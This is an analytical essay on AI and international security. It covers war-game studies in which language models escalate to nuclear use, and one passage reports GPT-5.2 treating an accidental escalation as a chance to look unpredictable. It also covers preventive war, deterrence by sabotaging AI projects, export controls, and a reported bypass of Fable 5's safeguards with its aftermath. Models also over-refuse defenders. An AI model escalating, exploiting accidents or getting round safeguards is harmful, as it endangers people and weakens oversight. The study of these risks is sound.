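Maas and colleagues found little serious interest among governments in letting AI launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. There are also technical obstacles, such as a shortage of reliable pictures of mobile missile launchers for training a model. But AI can affect the decision indirectly, through the computers that supply intelligence or the electricity grid that a command centre uses. Adding an automated safety check does not always help, because it makes the system more complicated and people may stop checking for themselves.

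AI tools need to be independent of each other, just as radars and satellites do. If two tools were trained on the same data or given the same corrupted report, their agreement is little more evidence than the output of one. An officer needs at least one source that doesn't pass through an AI model.

### Language models in simulated crises

Defence ministries are already exploring language models as advisers, so researchers have tested how such models act in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of eight imaginary countries, with one of five models controlling all eight each time. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

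In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each play the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

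| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages appear to be out of 14 for each model (12 games against rivals, plus both sides of the game against itself), so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, although the moves GPT-5.2 had chosen were already extreme. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games, but that does not mean they used nuclear weapons in all of those games.

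The study is particularly relevant to false alarms because accidents changed moves in 86% of the games, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident. The models sometimes tried to exploit this. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and treated this as an opportunity. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

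GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended war games and in every game with a deadline. The two sets of games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of it, an intruder might be able to change a model's advice just by inserting a false deadline into the briefing.

These results are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The models had no citizens to lose and no allies or generals to persuade, and every game had a winner. Payne gave the leaders personalities, and one leader was fond of risk. The models may also have been imitating the strategy books and thrillers in their training data. There were only 21 games, so a few different endings would change the percentages considerably.

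A fairer comparison gives people and models the same crisis. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did this with national security experts. It found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. These findings still concern recommendations, which an official can reject. A defence ministry that uses such a model could test how a deadline changes its advice by giving it the same crisis with and without one.

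## War over the control of AI itself

A government may also start a war without a false alarm or a mistake, because it correctly foresees that AI will soon make a rival much stronger and decides to fight while its own chances are still good. This would be a *preventive war*, one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Governments have long been tempted to fight such wars, though the historian A. J. P. Taylor probably overstated the case when he claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. Political scientists have a fairly precise account of when this temptation should lead to war.

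### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. Nobody can force states to keep their agreements, so a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Even if both governments understand each other perfectly and want to avoid war, the declining one still expects its rival to demand better terms as soon as it can get them. It may fear having to accept those terms even if it does not fear an attack.

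Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when the fear is great enough. Two states divide something valuable every year, such as the income from a disputed territory. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the value that a war would permanently destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

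Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the value, so *d* is 0.2 and Δ has to be more than 0.25 for the declining state to fight. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning today and will soon have an 80% chance, so Δ is 0.4. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60% chance of keeping the remaining 80% of the value, which is worth 48% on average. If it waits, the rising state can demand the 64% it could then expect from a war, which leaves the declining state with only 36%, so the declining state does better by fighting now. If the rising state's chance were going to rise only to 60%, waiting would leave the declining state with 52%, and it would keep the peace.

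An equal split would be better than war for both states, since the rising state can expect only 32% from fighting today. But both know that the rising state would not settle for half once it could get 64%.

Fearon's own condition for war is δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. Fearon counts the cost of war only once, so a very patient state would fight over even a small shift in power. Powell's version, in which the damage lasts, seems more realistic for a war between large economies.

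The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make generous concessions for many years before it is strong enough to stop making them. Fearon also points out that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it. European powers that gained territory, for example, used to let their rivals gain some too. A country with a leading AI model could similarly share the model.

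### How large a shift AI could cause

Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If a war would destroy half of what is at stake, Δ would have to be more than 1, but a change in probability cannot exceed 1. In Powell's model, two states that can destroy each other should therefore not choose an all-out preventive war, however much AI improves one side's tanks and aircraft. The exception would be AI that let one side destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons, because that side would then lose much less in a war.

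Fearon considers this exception in an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, will provide neither a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against one. Nobody could properly test a disarming attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its computers or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

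Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. If a government thinks the shift has a probability *r* and cannot find out until it is too late, Powell's condition becomes *r*Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. In the example above, the declining state would prefer to fight if it thought the shift more than 62.5% likely. A wrong belief could therefore cause a war, although leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival would also have to believe they could escape the worst of the retaliation.

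Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They were not much reassured by this, because a country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

Opinions differ on how much this adds to the risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, claims there is a significant risk of war before any state builds a *superintelligence*, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

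### When a leading model is stolen

Most changes in military power take years, but a thief can copy a model's weights in hours or days. The country that owns the model loses part of its lead and may want to attack before the thief can use the weights.

This opportunity would be short, and the victim might miss it completely. A preventive war makes sense only before the balance has changed, but theft by a state can go unnoticed for years, and a government that learns of it late faces a rival that has already caught up. Early discovery is more dangerous because the victim knows that its advantage is about to shrink, while the thief may still need months to find enough chips, adapt the model and put it to military use. Burdette and Demelash consider war relatively likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly, as the victim would be here.

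Theft can also remove a reason for war, because a country that feared being left behind has less to gain from attacking once it has a copy of the leading model. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed it. The theft ended the American monopoly sooner. Some prominent Americans had argued for a preventive war, but the government never started one.

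Stealing an AI model makes the thief less likely to attack and the victim more likely to. The effect on the thief is probably weaker than it looks, because a stolen model does not make the two sides equal. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies, and the rival will keep improving its own model. Even the fear of theft could do harm, because a government that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to exploit it quickly, which is what its rivals fear.

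Theft of a model's weights by a criminal gang or a terrorist group is a different danger. It would change the balance of power between two states only if the thieves sold the weights to one state or published them, giving both the same model.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a state cannot trust a rising rival's promises, it may look for a way to stop the rise without a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one. The paper is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. It predicts that states will deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like one. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed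 in return.

The proposal includes a series of increasingly severe steps. The drawbacks in the table are judgements.

| Step | What the threatened state does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the rival's project has got | Looks the same as stealing the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil the training of a model | The rival may blame its own engineers and start again |
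| Open cyberattack | Disables a data center's cooling or power supply | May cut off services to people nearby |
| Physical strikes | Hits data centers with missiles or other weapons | Is an armed attack on the rival's territory |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks other targets | May be the war it was supposed to prevent |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this arrangement could be stable because sabotage is much easier than protection. A large AI project depends on thousands of people, a complicated supply chain and buildings that a missile can reach. Moving everything underground would add years and enormous expense. If each side knows that the other can ruin its project, neither gains much by racing for dominance. The arrangement would also avoid the commitment problem, because a state that can stop its rival's dangerous project does not have to trust the rival's promises.

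They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own, so they want states to agree on a clear order of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, which would have been hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has done anything violent, based on what it thinks the rival is about to build.

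### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can only stop a project it knows about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centers because these are the easiest to count, and could miss a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

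Arnold sees danger in both false alarms and missed warnings. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack needlessly, or it might overlook a new design and act too late. Either side might also attack first because it fears that the other will panic and attack. More spying would not necessarily help, because the country being spied on cannot tell whether the spies are there to check its progress or steal its technology.

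Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centers that only serve consumers, and suggest that AI could help verify what a rival is doing if development later needs fewer computers or spreads over more places. Arnold objects that these tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

The largest sites are currently easy to find. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts and has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. But a satellite photograph does not show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Arnold is probably right that this is the weakest part of the proposal.

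Sarah Kreps, in her essay for the AGI collection, also thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Openness seems more useful than speed, since a fast race in secret would leave even less time to correct a mistake.

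### Whether sabotage could stop a project

The best evidence that data centers are physically vulnerable comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused outages in the region. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia, among others, as possible military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, a project to build computing power for OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that Iran did not carry out the threat.

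The strikes showed that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings, but they are poor evidence about preventive war because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran. There is no good evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from gaining a lead in AI. Its later list also included Boeing and the software company Palantir, which suggests it was looking for American companies that it could hurt or that it associated with the American military. The attacks also don't show whether two countries at peace would stay out of a war after one bombed the other's data center.

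Damaging a building is easier than stopping an AI project, because developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and their researchers still know how they trained the model. By Arnold's count, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models in 2025, some of them spread over several sites. MIRI, a research institute that wants strict limits on AI development, also doubts in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage could prevent progress. Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

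A delay caused by sabotage can be valuable if the two sides use it to negotiate, but it can also reverse their positions. If the leading country is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back a year, its rival takes a six-month lead, and the victim has the same reason to attack that its rival had before.

Sabotage would work best against a project that needs one enormous site, and much less well if developers could train a leading model across many smaller ones. A state that expected its rival to spread out its sites or strengthen its defences would have a reason to attack early. This would recreate the commitment problem, because one side would be about to lose its ability to sabotage the other.

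### Red lines and retaliation

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. MIRI argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. One possible red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with hardly any people involved. But AI can take over this research gradually. A government prepared to bomb a fully automated laboratory would have to decide whether one that was 60% automated was close enough, and how to measure that percentage. A developer could also make many small advances, each too minor to justify a war.

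The proposed inspections could help if the two governments agreed on what to look for, such as very large training runs. They would then have something like an arms control agreement, which is hard to negotiate with a country that is threatening sabotage.

Retaliation may be harder still to control. Covert sabotage is the least likely to provoke it, but it does not warn a rival that does not know why its project failed. Mueller points out that covert sabotage is also harder to deter. An open attack sends a clear warning but puts the victim's leaders under pressure to respond. A victim that identified its attacker would not have to respond in kind. A country with few foreign data centers to target might attack a military base or a satellite instead.

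The proposal's main safeguards are an agreed order of escalation and remote data centers, which a state could strike while killing few civilians. Both would probably reduce the harm from a single attack. But states would also be more tempted to attack a target if they could do so without killing many people, and a government that had just lost a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might not follow an order of escalation it had accepted in calmer times.

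Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. They conclude that capable states will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so the remaining choice is whether to make those threats safer. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, and MIRI agrees that states cannot be expected to do nothing. It is a weaker reason to rely on the threats for peace, because states that make them may still misjudge what a rival is building or how it will respond.

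Other proposals aim to reduce the fear that makes an attack attractive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mueller's essay includes rewards for a state that does not attack, such as more openness or a share of the technology. These measures also face the commitment problem, because a state that is pulling ahead can stop sharing.

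A country can become more resilient without relying on a rival's promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. This would make Powell's Δ smaller, because a country that expects its power grid, armed forces and nuclear command system to withstand a rival's best AI has less to lose by waiting.

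## Who may have the technology: export limits and restricted access

Making a country resilient takes years. In the meantime, governments limit exports of chips and occasionally of models. Developers keep weights private, and some practise *restricted access*, which means releasing a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users they have checked and approved. They also monitor users and cut off those who misuse a model.

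The table compares these controls. Its entries are judgements.

| Control | Whom it mainly stops | Whom it misses | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Companies in rival states that want to train large models | Anyone who needs only a few chips | Copying and reproduction of models; the balance of power between states |
| Limits on exporting models | Foreign customers of a country's own developers | Criminals at home; users of foreign models | Escape of the capability |
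| Keeping weights private | People who cannot steal or copy a model | Capable states; rival developers | Escape of the capability |
| Identity checks and approved users | Anonymous and unskilled attackers | Insiders and people with stolen accounts | Escape, and attacks that need the best model |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Careless or repeated misuse | Anyone who runs a copy of their own | Attacks; investigators' ability to assign blame |

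### Chips

American rules restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country's data centers. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If a data center won't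 provide information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their data center starts serving a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

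The limit slows the training of a model far more than it prevents its use. The government measures computing power by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the limit of 12 million comes to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Performing 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the most advanced models in an earlier American rule, would take more than four years at that speed, and longer in practice because real training runs well below the theoretical speed. But a model with one terabyte of weights fits on about 13 H100 chips, so the roughly 750 chips allowed under the limit could hold more than 50 copies.

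The rule should therefore make it harder for a Chinese company to reproduce a leading model, or for China to make full use of a stolen one. It will hardly affect criminals. The hacker who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies needed about $5,000 of computing power.

A restricted company could presumably stay under the limit by renting chips from several unconnected data centers. Training one large model across them would be slow, but hacking agents can work separately in each one. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because the department thought existing law did not. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

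### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In January 2025, the United States also issued a general rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government did not believe that any existing model had reached that threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. That left no standing American licence requirement specifically for model weights, but the government can still restrict a particular model by direct order, as it did in June.

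On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of approved organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

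After learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

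Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the order did little to keep the ability from foreign attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

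On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

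Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners and the remaining American ones. The order, which was meant to protect American security, had taken a defensive tool away from American defenders for more than two weeks. They could still use the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

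The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI replied that it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI has since made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available with standard safeguards.

### Whether to publish weights

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still correct a mistake by improving a filter, as Anthropic did in June, or by withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't fix or withdraw the copies others have downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that even well-meaning users who train an open model further may accidentally weaken its safeguards. Keeping weights private also stops criminals and terrorists who could neither steal a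 model nor train one.

But open models have benefits. Researchers can examine them, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records or details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. The June order gave foreign users another reason to prefer open models, because no government can switch off a model they've already downloaded. The economic benefits are harder to measure. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but this covers all open-source software, not just AI models.

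The think tank proposes a compromise in which developers publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough, with stricter tests for more capable models. This seems sensible for any one developer, but it does much less to limit what attackers can get, because one company may publish a model as capable as one that a competitor has withheld for safety reasons.

Few laws prevented this at the end of 2026. The American rule of 2025 exempted published weights, and the government later withdrew the rule. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open ones, to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not ban publishing the models.

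### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of what defenders can do with a restricted model. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, health care and communications. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

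The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Companies can often repair their own software quickly. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Progress has been slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. It pays outside security firms to check many of the suspected flaws before it reports them, and this checking has become the main bottleneck.

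| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself. By November, Anthropic (2026) had found nearly 38,000 suspected flaws in total and had not yet reported most of them to anyone who could fix them. Some maintainers had already asked it in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

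The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws. Anthropic's total of 629 is meant to include every fix the company knows about, but outsiders can't check that figure against the list. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reported vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

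The model also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Even if only half of the several thousand flaws are serious, that is still a large number.

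VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter most, while Anthropic sells tools for finding and fixing them, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomes the discoveries but rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details.

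### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI gives different users different levels of access to its models. Its programme for security work, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026, when OpenAI also introduced a specialised model called GPT-5.6-Cyber.

| Access | Intended work | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secure programming, code review and repairs | General models with the usual safeguards |
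| Daybreak Blue | Defensive work by approved users, such as finding flaws and studying malware | Fewer refusals from some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced defence and authorised attacks on systems to test them | Fewer refusals from the Astra models too, and access to specialised cyber models |

OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even within the Red tier. The Astra models, which may have a critical level of hacking ability, normally keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. These tiers are more flexible than all-or-nothing access because a small company can get some help with defence without also getting a tool that writes working attacks.

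Identity checks should stop a lone attacker who wants to stay anonymous. They are weaker against someone with a respectable employer, and they don't stop a thief who has a customer's password. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April got in through an approved contractor's account.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approved users can still misuse a model, so developers also monitor what people ask for. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. But a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in a program, so Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless. Anyone who gets slightly past this barrier should still be far from the most dangerous functions.

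Models that refuse requests that could help attackers also refuse some requests from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Approved-user programmes are partly meant to solve this problem, because a developer that knows its customers can refuse them less often.

A *jailbreak* is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy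 it is to use and how easy it is to find. The method in Amazon's report would presumably have scored low on added ability if weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have chosen a milder response in June if such a scale had existed.

Monitoring can stop an attack that is under way, but only if the attacker depends on the developer's computers.

### How much protection a delay can buy

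Keeping a model restricted protects people only if they repair their systems before attackers get a similar one. Suppose that the number of unrepaired systems halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose a restricted model's abilities become openly available after four months. If the number of unrepaired systems halves every month, about 6% remain exposed by then. If it halves every six months, as might happen with industrial equipment, about 63% remain exposed.

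| Time for unrepaired systems to halve | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 55 days | 22% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 25% |
| 8.5 months | 72% | 38% |

The 55-day rate is close to one that Verizon, an American telecommunications company, measured. Its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to use.

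The slowest rate comes from Project Glasswing. On 22 May, 1,499 of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers had no known fix. Maintainers fixed 532 reported flaws by 2 November. Even if all 532 were among the 1,499, 65% of the 1,499 still had no fix after more than five months, so the number of unfixed flaws was taking at least eight and a half months to halve. This estimate probably understates how fast maintainers work, because some of the reports were mistaken or duplicates and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But it also leaves out the time users take to install a fix after its release.

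Anthropic also says that serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out the many flaws still unfixed, which would explain why it sounds so much more encouraging.

Industrial equipment may well be slower to update than office computers, since some plants can install updates only during planned maintenance. The six-month rate is still a guess. The formula also leaves out systems that will never get a patch, such as machines running certain versions of PHP.

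Repairing systems twice as fast protects as many of them as keeping the model restricted for twice as long, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. With a six-month halving time and a four-month delay, either change would reduce the exposed share from 63% to 40%. Unlike a longer restriction, faster repair still helps after the restricted model escapes.

The delay may also be shorter than developers expect. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By August, it considered an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, equal to Mythos 5.

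Repairing faster is also risky, because updates can themselves cause failures. In 2008 the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia shut down for 48 hours after an engineer installed an update on one office computer. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system, and the safety system treated the missing data as a shortage of cooling water. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing its repair for a serious processor flaw because the repair was making some computers restart unexpectedly. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted far more organisations than most cyberattacks do.

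If a hurried update stopped one plant in 200 for a day (an invented figure), installing it at 10,000 plants would cause 50 outages without any attacker. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few plants first, but this leaves the others exposed to attack for longer. They have to weigh the risk of an outage from the update against the risk of an attack, which depends on whether anyone can reach the equipment from the internet.

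### The dispute over restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that even a short delay is valuable, and that it matters who gets the technology last. Terrorist groups fear retaliation less than states do, and probably have to wait until someone publishes a model. Restriction can therefore reduce the danger considerably even if it doesn't stop the most capable spies.

Critics reply that restriction also excludes most of the people who need protection. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need access to the most advanced tools, but it had announced only roughly 200 partners by June, at most about 0.2% of that number. A water company in a poor country is unlikely to be among them, and the June order showed that even an approved foreign partner can lose access overnight.

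Anthropic gives access first to organisations whose software many others use. When one of them fixes a flaw, all its users can benefit. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. This is a good way to use limited access, but it won't help a water company whose controllers have a weak password or came from a supplier that no longer exists.

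Restricting access also gives a few companies and governments a lot of power. A developer can help some firms repair their products months before their competitors learn of the danger. It may also profit from the fear its own model creates, as The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out about Anthropic's sales of security tools. Project Glasswing's early confidentiality terms made this concern more serious, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners may now share what they find with outsiders. Public rules for admission and a right of appeal would also help. Letting a government decide who gets access would not remove the problem, because officials could favour friendly companies or countries.

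Frustrated users may also switch to models with fewer controls. A defender who urgently needs to analyse malware will not wait weeks for approval if an open model can do the job, and the developer then loses a customer whose activity it could have monitored. Attackers can switch just as easily, and the FBI found that most of the attackers' ARTEX systems it examined ran on Chinese models. The ease of switching weakens the case for blocking tasks that any open model can do, but it is a poor reason to release abilities that no open model yet has.

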